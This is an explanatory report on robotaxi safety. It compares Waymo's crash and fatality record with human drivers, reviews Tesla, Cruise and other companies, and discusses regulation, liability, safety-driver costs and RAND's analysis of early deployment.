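A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re reported that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage insurance claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Claims are useful evidence because people who suffer losses have a strong reason to file them. But Waymo helped write this study too, and the injury result is based on only two claims.

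### Deaths

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. At the national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, there would have been only three or four deaths, partly because that rate counts a death once even when several vehicles are involved.

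At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of June 2026, and a third died that August.

On January 19, 2025, a fast-moving car rear-ended a Waymo car waiting at a red light in San Francisco. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five, according to SegmentFault.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Tempe slowed to turn into a parking lot and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist ran into its rear corner and fell into the road, according to the crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page. Another car then hit the motorcyclist, who died in the hospital.

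The third death was in Dallas, late on August 7, 2026. In *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, Alvarez (2026) reports that an SUV hit a man who had stepped into the street and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo car. The Waymo car had detected him from about 150 feet away and had already slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph in case he crossed. He hit the left rear side of the car, which then stopped. Police said nobody was at fault.

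The Dallas crash began much like the Cruise crash in San Francisco, but Waymo's car slowed for a pedestrian who hadn't yet reached its lane, whereas Cruise's had sped up.

Waymo's robotaxis had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026, against six expected at the human rate. This is encouraging but very uncertain, because it is compatible with a fatal crash rate anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, which is why it combines them with serious injuries.

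Deaths may not have fallen by the same 95% as that combined group. Both of the earlier deaths should be among Waymo's three crashes in the group, while for human drivers only about one in ten such crashes is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly, but deaths may have fallen by less than serious injuries.

The causes of the deaths are more reassuring. In all three cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car or hit the victim first. If human drivers are mainly responsible for half of the fatal crashes they are in, they would be expected to cause about three over Waymo's miles, with only about a 5% chance of causing none. This is decent evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, although it depends on early accounts of who was responsible.

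Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The company ran these simulations itself, so they are weaker evidence than its record on the road.

Further serious crashes have happened since the period covered by the published figures. On November 16, 2026, a fast-moving oncoming vehicle hit a stopped Waymo car in Phoenix and pushed it into another one. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that one person, apparently the driver of the oncoming vehicle, had life-threatening injuries.

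### Do the comparisons flatter Waymo?

Waymo has an interest in a good result, and it chose the benchmark, the method and the types of crash to highlight. But it takes its crash data from reports that federal law requires, lists the crashes it counted, and lets anyone download the data. Its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in a blog post by Waymo (2026), thinks the conclusions are stronger because the results are consistent across cities.

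The IIHS study is the best answer to this criticism, although two of its three researchers had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for this kind of study. That connection is a reason to want more independent research, but not to dismiss the 68% reduction.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. A human-driven car always has a driver who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes at several companies with human ones and found that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in how often someone was hurt. Someone was injured in 44% of the crashes with occupied robotaxis and 14% of those with empty ones.

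Waymo's advantage shrinks under unfavorable assumptions but doesn't disappear. Its 82% reduction would be about 72% if all the cars had carried people and injuries had risen in proportion, and about 54% if the IIHS's regional benchmark for San Francisco were also used. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off also fell by 82%.

Robotaxis add traffic when they drive empty, which could cancel some of the safety benefit. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but its own result implies a higher threshold. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. In California, they recently drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger.

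The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver or a professional taxi driver might be a better comparison, but there is no good public data on how many miles those groups drive. The average is still the right benchmark for estimating how road deaths change when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it can't show whether a Waymo car would be safer with a safety driver.

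Road conditions could also make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human-driver crashes. Crashes on slow roads tend to be less severe. Waymo's weighting by area should correct for some of this, but not all. Its cars also stay on roads the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and the five cities in the data get hardly any snow.

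### Who hits whom?

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 24 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo car from another direction or ran into a moving one. The Waymo car wasn't touched in two crashes, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four.

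Waymo wrote the descriptions that this review relied on, which could bias the result. Jang found signs of such bias when a language model classified crashes from the companies' descriptions. The form's data on points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

The data on which vehicle struck the other still favor the robotaxis. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

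Waymo's cars seem to have a problem with stopping in bad places. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway it wasn't approved to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

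Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because nothing touched the Waymo car. The human benchmark also leaves out vehicles that cause a crash without being hit, because police data don't count them. But a driverless car may be more likely than a human driver to stop in a traffic lane, so these omissions probably favor Waymo.

In another crash, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked hard but ran over his foot. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. His foot wasn't broken. The Waymo car made things worse by staying still, whereas Cruise's car had injured a woman by moving after a crash. A safety driver could have got out, looked and then backed up.

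### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, and that a human driver would have slowed less.

Waymo may well be right about braking, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly before braking. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit the child, about 40 feet outside a school zone with a limit of 15 mph. If the car had braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child from 15 mph, but would have hit the child at about 19 mph from 25 mph.

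The car was therefore much safer than a driver driving at the legal limit and somewhat less safe than one who had slowed to school-zone speed. The crash adds one injury to Waymo's statistics, which can't change the overall rate much, but it shows why fast braking isn't enough around children.

### Harm that crash rates miss

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today points out that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report to the federal government. The much longer ambulance delay during San Francisco's power cut would also be missing from this data.

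Nobody has published how often robotaxis cause these delays, or how often human drivers do. Blocked ambulances would have to lead to many deaths to outweigh the benefit of 55 fewer serious crashes, and there's no sign of that many. But the crash data can't rule out some deaths. Cities could record every delay and what happened to the patient.

Software recalls reveal another risk that injury rates can miss. One Waymo recall concerned cars illegally passing school buses, and a pass that hits nobody doesn't add to the injury rate, however dangerous it was. The same fault can affect every car in a fleet, while a careless human drives only one car, but an update can fix the whole fleet at once. The recall is evidence that Waymo's cars had a dangerous fault, but it doesn't show that they were more dangerous overall than human drivers.

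The long-run average can also be slow to reveal a fleet-wide fault. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too little data on each. A new release could therefore be worse than the old ones for months before the difference appeared in the total.

### Gaps in the federal data

Researchers can't repeat the Waymo comparison for most other companies without their mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

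Companies often filed several reports about the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. Companies also describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selected only "None" would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Studies that treat every tow as a sign of a severe crash will also make robotaxis look worse than they are. Only the robotaxi was towed in 791 crashes, while only the other vehicle was towed in 159. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't continue driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home. Greater damage probably doesn't explain the difference, since robotaxis are usually the ones standing still.

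### Tesla's record

Tesla's published crash rates come mostly from cars with a safety monitor on board, so they can't show how safe its driverless cars are. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. It concluded that human drivers were four times as safe by Tesla's own benchmark.

That conclusion is shaky. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles amount to 17.5 per million miles, about five times the human rate that the IIHS found in Austin. But the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, its comparable rate would be close to the human one. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold just before Tesla's service began.

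The estimate of 800,000 miles may also include cars outside Austin, since Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 250,000 miles there by October 2025. If so, the crash rate in Austin was higher than Fortune's figure.

Once Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions in May 2026, Electrek found 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a safety monitor on board. The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire, and in several cases another vehicle had hit a stopped Tesla. Understanding AI found that Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. The crashes seem mostly minor, but the monitors may have prevented worse ones.

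Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Electrek (2026) reported that in March 2026 Tesla was running one unsupervised car at a time in a small part of Austin. Tesla says its driverless cars passed one million miles in early September.

By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would have about 3.25 injury crashes over a million miles, and about 0.17 crashes with a serious injury. Even if Tesla had no injury crashes in that distance, it would barely have shown that its cars were safer than human drivers, and it would have shown almost nothing about serious injuries or deaths.

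Tesla's federal reports aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla would also have to publish the mileage breakdown that Teoh and colleagues want from every company.

### Why Waymo's record doesn't vouch for other companies

Waymo's results show that a driverless car can have far fewer crashes than human drivers, but they can't be assumed to apply to another company's car, which has different software, sensors, remote staff and rules for deciding when it is ready.

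The IIHS researchers found that Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police in a little more than 5 million miles, or about eight per million miles. That is roughly six times Waymo's rate in the same study and twice the rate for human drivers. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, but Waymo's rate there was only 1.56 per million miles. Both companies had driverless permits from the same state, and both told the public that their cars would make the roads safer.

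Other companies have published too little data for a similar test. Zoox reported five injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, and May Mobility reported two, but both companies had small driverless fleets, and some of the cars that crashed had safety drivers. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering itself, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

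The Chinese company Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, enough to measure injury rates quite precisely. But the Chinese government doesn't publish the crash data, and Steven Shladover, the Berkeley researcher who compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates, says censors remove posts about crashes. In April, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

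## What has limited the pressure to remove drivers?

By the earlier cost estimates, a company could profit from removing its safety drivers even if its cars were then several times as dangerous as human drivers. Several companies still kept their drivers for years. Unfinished software explains some of the delay, since a car that keeps getting stuck doesn't work well as a taxi. But some states also banned cars from operating without a driver inside, and companies had reason to fear what a bad crash would cost them.

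### Permits in California

California has let companies test automated cars with a safety driver since 2014, but it had no permit for testing without one until April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo began its driverless tests near Phoenix in the fall of 2017, when they were not yet legal in California, its home state. Phoenix also has wide roads and dry weather, so the law was probably not the only reason Waymo tested there.

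A company needs approval from two agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The DMV decides whether the car can drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it can carry passengers, first in a pilot program and later for fares. To charge for driverless rides, the company needs the DMV's commercial permit and a passenger safety plan, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The commissioners then vote on the application.

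By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a safety driver. Only six had ever received one to test without a driver, and three had received one for driverless commercial service. Many of the 36 may never have applied for a driverless permit, so these numbers don't show how often the state rejects applications.

Pony.ai's crash in October 2021 is better evidence. A rounding error made the software shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. An average takeover in the experiments described earlier took about as long. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, and when it let Pony.ai resume testing in late 2022, it required a safety driver.

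By June 2026, the DMV had taken action against only two permit holders, Pony.ai and Cruise. One reason may be that its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, which is severe for an incident such as blocking a fire engine. The rules it adopted in April 2026 also let it reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require an employee in the car under certain conditions. A regulator is more likely to use a penalty that won't close the company, so the new powers could put drivers back sooner.

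The minimum of 50,000 test miles with a safety driver is a much weaker restraint. Waymo's California fleet drives that far in just over three hours. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a death can only show that a fleet's death rate is below about 5,500 times the human rate. The DMV therefore has to rely on the company's safety case.

California also requires companies to keep remote staff for their driverless cars. Since 2018, every driverless car has needed a communication link that lets a remote operator check its location and status and talk to passengers. The 2026 rules add training and license requirements for remote staff, but the DMV accepts foreign licenses, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines.

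### Arizona and Texas

A company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in automated cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. The California DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had invited the company. One of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg there 15 months later. Uber had safety drivers in both states, so its dispute with California was about permits and reporting. But the move put its cars under weaker oversight, which the NTSB later listed as a contributing factor in Herzberg's death.

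Ducey formally allowed driverless cars in March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. In his order, he asked companies to state in writing, among other things, that their cars complied with federal law and could reach a minimal risk condition if the software failed.

Texas required no driverless permit at all until recently. Its legislature passed a permit law in 2025, and the state began enforcing it on May 28, 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes a much lighter system than California's:

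| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before driverless operation | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and a safety case | Written statements that the cars meet the requirements, and a plan for emergency services |
| Approval | The DMV judges the application; passenger service also needs the Public Utilities Commission | The state must approve any application that is complete |
| Grounds for action | Include unreasonable risk and misrepresenting safety information | The car is unsafe, and its driving has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury |
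| Speed | Immediate suspension is possible | The company first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem |

Texas can immediately suspend a company that fails to update its paperwork, but if the company's cars are dangerous, the state must first give it time to fix the fault and certify that it has done so. If the company appeals a suspension, Texas must hold a hearing within 60 days of the state's final decision or lift the suspension.

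If a Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian in Texas while this law was in force, her injuries would have met the threshold. But Cruise had a software fix ready the following month, so its cars might have stayed in service. The law doesn't list misleading the department about a crash as a ground for suspension.

Tesla is the clearest evidence that the choice of state affects when the driver leaves. It gave driverless rides in Austin from January 2026, months before Texas required authorization, while its California ride service still had human drivers in early 2026. California had not refused Tesla permission. The state's Public Utilities Commission had told ABC7 News, in *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, that Tesla had no approval to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles and hadn't applied for any. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, from Mexico Business News, reports that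 Musk complained about the state's long approval process in October 2024 but said he would be "shocked" if approval didn't come the next year. Tesla wasn't reporting the test miles that an application would need.

Some companies are careful even where rules are light, as in Phoenix, where Waymo had its best result in the IIHS study. But a state that relies on companies' own safety claims can't distinguish Waymo from a less careful company like Cruise until their cars start to crash.

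### Federal rules and the Cybercab

Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but include no test of how well an automated driving system drives. A Tesla Model Y has a steering wheel and pedals, so it meets the standards even with nobody in the driver's seat. The standards have therefore done little to keep drivers in ordinary cars, though they have held back cars built without a place for a driver.

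GM asked NHTSA in 2022 to exempt the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel that it was building for Cruise. GM still had no exemption when it shelved the Origin in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty about the design. Amazon's Zoox also asked for an exemption, and NHTSA approved a limited commercial service in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. An exemption normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. At that rate, Tesla would need 400 years to reach its goal of a million robotaxis, which may be why it didn't ask for an exemption.

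Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every standard that applied to it. NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 1,000 cars on September 3, the day the service began, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. One concerns a rule that a "foot control" must operate the brakes, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). In others, the agency asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them, since federal law prohibits companies from disabling required safety equipment.

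NHTSA ordered Tesla to prove that its Cybercab is legal to sell. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond and got until October 30. The public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). According to Lambert (2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*), $139 million is at stake. That equals a safety driver's wages for about 70 million miles, far more than Tesla's driverless cars had driven.

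The inquiry hadn't stopped the Cybercab by early November, and the brake-pedal requirement may not last, because NHTSA has proposed dropping it for cars that only software can drive. The proposal is reasonable as a rule about equipment, since a pedal doesn't make the software any better. But the pedal also makes it possible to put a safety driver back, and the federal government has no driving test to replace that safeguard. In July, it was working on rules for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

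NHTSA can also order recalls, which require a company to fix a known fault, as Waymo did after its cars passed stopped school buses. But the fix is usually a software update, and the cars keep operating without safety drivers.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove the strongest state restraints. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

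A national standard could improve on Texas's system of written statements, but it could also end California's power to put a driver back in the car, a power no federal agency has used. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, made a broader version of this objection in January, when Brooks (2026) told the House that some proposals before it would eliminate state and local laws that protect road users.

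No federal standard covers remote assistance. In February 2026, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States, according to Senator Markey's office. Markey has promised a bill that would set standards for remote operators' location, qualifications and connection delays. A separate bill on driverless trucks would require remote staff to work from the US, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). As of mid-July, House leaders didn't expect to bring the highway package containing the truck bill to a vote until after the August recess.

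### Who answers for an empty car?

Germany and Britain have both tried to settle in advance who is responsible when nobody is driving.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless car to have a "technical supervisor", a human who can remotely switch off the automated driving system and approve maneuvers it proposes. For example, if the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a maneuver for the supervisor to approve. Supervisors, who are mostly deciders in Koopman's terms, don't have to watch the car constantly and couldn't have braked for Elaine Herzberg.

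The car's owner must make sure someone does the supervisor's job and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. The owner is liable for injuries, up to €10 million per crash, even if no one proves fault, so a victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer, responsible for how the car drives. A licensed operator is responsible for overseeing journeys on which nobody in the car could take over, including any breakdowns. The Act requires cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

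The British model seems better suited to preventing another Tempe, where the only person prosecuted was the employee in the car. German law, however, guarantees that a qualified human is available, while British law gives operators more freedom to decide how to oversee their cars. There is little evidence yet that either law has changed a company's decision. Neither country has a driverless fleet on the scale of Waymo's, and the British government didn't plan to have its full system running until the second half of 2027.

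### Lawsuits and insurance

American companies face less predictable costs after a death. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver was using Tesla's driver-assistance software and had reached for a dropped phone. About $200 million of the award was punitive, and Tesla said it would appeal.

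The break-even calculation used federal estimates that value the harm of a death at about $11 million, and a $243 million verdict is more than 20 times that. At $2.00 a mile in saved wages, a company would need about 120 million driverless miles to save $243 million. That is over 100 times the driverless distance Tesla had covered by early September, but less than half of Waymo's total. The threat of one huge verdict should therefore restrain a company most when its fleet is small, which is also when the least is known about its cars.

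Liability is one of the few restraints on robotaxi companies that gets stronger as their cars become less safe. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. That criticism is fair if large verdicts slow down a company whose cars prevent injuries, but large verdicts also discourage companies whose cars cause more injuries.

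Insurance should work in a similar way, because an insurer can charge a dangerous fleet more or refuse to cover it. The legal minimums are too low to guarantee this. Texas requires $1 million of cover during a ride, the same as for ride-hailing drivers, and California requires $5 million. Both are well below the estimated harm of a single death. Insurers may have privately delayed a driverless launch, but no company has said so.

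### Losing a market

Arizona had welcomed Uber, but Governor Ducey suspended its testing eight days after the Tempe crash. Uber closed its Arizona program that May. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. After one crash in which nobody died, Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California and then its whole driverless business.

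Judging a fleet by a single crash makes some sense, because all its cars run the same software. Waymo kept its permits after both crashes, so this threat mainly affects the company at fault.

A company's partners can have the same worry. In May 2025, about two weeks after Aurora began running trucks in Texas with nobody on board, it put an observer back in the driver's seat. The truck maker PACCAR had requested the change because some parts of its truck were prototypes. Aurora said the observer wasn't needed for safety. No regulator had asked for the change, so it is unusually good evidence that a business partner can get a company to put a human back in the vehicle.

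Public opinion is a less clear restraint. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, cited by the California State Assembly, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Waymo has still expanded to 14 cities, and the school bus and ambulance incidents don't seem to have slowed its expansion.

### Should the law keep a human on board?

Unions have asked legislators to require a human in the vehicle. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills backed by the Teamsters that would have required a trained person in every heavy automated truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing in 2023 that the state's agencies already had enough authority. In April 2026, the DMV allowed driverless trucks on public roads after 500,000 test miles with a driver.

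Labor has had more success elsewhere. Earlier versions of Congressman Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act left out trucks, probably to avoid a fight with unions, according to Gallagher in *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. New York State law required a person behind the wheel when Waymo began testing in New York City in 2025, so Waymo used safety drivers there while its cars ran without them in other states.

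The safety argument for requiring safety drivers is that a person on board can do tasks that remote staff do badly, such as checking under the car after a crash. A mandate would also protect some of the jobs that robotaxis eliminate. The arguments against a mandate are that safety drivers become less attentive as the software improves, and that they make the service too expensive to replace ordinary driving. If the software is already much safer than human drivers, a mandate that keeps robotaxis off the road will cause some injuries.

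The value of a safety driver also varies a lot between companies. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles. Safety drivers would have cost about $100 million over that distance. If they had prevented three in five of the crashes, the share Waymo estimated in Phoenix, each prevented crash would have cost about $2.6 million. Cruise had 41 such crashes in roughly 5 million miles, so at the same rates each prevented crash would have cost about $400,000.

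Both figures are well above the average harm of a crash, so a blanket mandate would need another justification, such as jobs or protection against a rare disaster. But a safety driver would have been about six times better value at Cruise than at Waymo. That favors California's approach of requiring one when a company's record is bad, provided the state knows the record.

### Which restraints depend on honest data?

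Regulators can check some restraints by looking at the car. Others work only if the company reports accurately:

| Restraint | What someone has to know | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A required driver or brake pedal | Whether it is there | Anyone who looks |
| California's permits | How the car performs, and what it did in a crash | Mostly the company |
| Texas's authorization | Whether the car is dangerous, and whether the company has fixed it | Public complaints, police and the company |
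| Lawsuits | What went wrong, and who knew | Company records that a court can demand |
| Reputation | That something happened | Witnesses, news reports and the company |

The easiest rules to check have little to do with how well the software drives. A regulator can see that a Cybercab has no pedals but not how often it nearly hits a cyclist. The restraints most closely tied to danger are also the easiest for a company to weaken by withholding information, as Cruise did for three weeks. Lawsuits are a partial exception, because a victim's lawyers can demand internal documents. But lawsuits come years later, and a private settlement may keep the documents secret.

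California's new traffic notices have this weakness too. An officer who sees a driverless car break the law leaves a notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalty for the violation. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what matters is what happens afterwards. But the DMV can't act on a notice that never reaches it.

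Other parts of the 2026 rules should help. Companies must now report their mileage, system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, even after they enter commercial service. They must also keep sending California their crash reports if the federal government stops requiring them. Nationally, the AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would require companies to report mileage and unplanned stops. When California considered wider reporting for ride services, Waymo supported more transparency, but Tesla called the extra reports "burdensome", according to Electrek.

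Britain has the strictest rules on honesty about safety. Under the 2024 Act, a company commits a crime if it gives false safety information about its cars or withholds it, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. American prosecutors had to rely on a general law against false records in federal investigations when they fined Cruise.

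## Is it acceptable to remove human review from lethal risks to save money?

If a company reports its crashes honestly and its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, safety drivers would still prevent some of the remaining crashes, but their wages would exceed the value of the harm they prevented. Ordinary driving causes about $0.42 of harm per mile, by the federal estimates used earlier. Waymo's safety drivers in Phoenix prevented three-fifths of contacts. If software alone caused as much harm as ordinary driving and a safety driver prevented three-fifths of it, the driver would prevent about $0.25 of harm per mile and cost $2.00 per mile in wages. In a car that caused 80% less harm than a human driver, a safety driver would prevent about $0.05 of harm per mile.

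By this arithmetic, a safety driver is worth the wages only if the software alone is about eight times as dangerous as a human driver. The estimate of harm already counts lost lives, so the same money could probably prevent more deaths if spent on safer crossings. But a robotaxi company keeps the saved wages or lowers its fares, and lower fares improve safety only if they get people to switch from more dangerous cars.

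### How many lives does waiting cost?

In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never saved lives under any conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

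RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios in detail. In one, autonomous cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

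Kalra and Groves assumed that automated cars improve faster once they are in wide use, because the software learns from the miles it drives. Said (2017) reports in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* that Kalra compared the cars to new human drivers, who need to be on the road to become good. But the simulations can't confirm that wide use speeds up improvement, because the user enters the rate of improvement and the model calculates the deaths, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*.

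A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that 53,000 people a year would die on the roads without automated cars, and that the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line until it reaches 80%. This reproduces both of RAND's totals to within 2%, and it is easy to vary:

| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2040, already 90% safer | 570,000 |
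| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% in 2035 | 1.1 million |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% only in 2040 | 1.1 million |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 46% in 2035 and then stalling | 570,000 |
| Launch in 2020, never more than 10% safer | 130,000 |

If an early launch didn't speed up learning at all, and the cars became 90% safer only in 2040, the early launch would still save about half a million more lives than waiting. People take decades to replace their cars, so a 20-year head start matters more than a five-year delay in making the cars 90% safer. But if the cars stall at less than about 46% safer after the launch, waiting for the better car saves more lives. That could happen, because RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that makers might have incentives to build cars "only as safe as required".

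Waymo's experience partly supports the learning assumption. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) claims that nothing substitutes for driving without a human in the car, because human supervision and simulation can hide situations that the software would otherwise have to handle. But Waymo also uses simulation to find some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them on the road. It also has a commercial reason to praise driverless miles, since it has far more of them than Tesla.

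Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80% over its first 7.1 million driverless miles and is now 82% overall. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come before the company ran a large driverless fleet. This comparison probably understates what Waymo has learned, because it kept moving into unfamiliar cities, but it still gives little support for launching a mediocre car so that it can improve with driverless experience.

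RAND's scenarios also leave out the option of launching early and keeping the safety driver, which robotaxi companies had. Safety drivers for all of Waymo's driverless miles would have cost about $540 million, which Alphabet could have afforded. Safety drivers for 1% of all American driving would cost about $66 billion a year. A rich company can therefore afford safety drivers while it finds out whether its software is safe, but nobody can afford them in enough cars to save hundreds of thousands of lives. *The Enemy of Good* is a strong argument for removing drivers from cars that are already safe, but a much weaker one for removing them before anyone knows whether the cars are safe.

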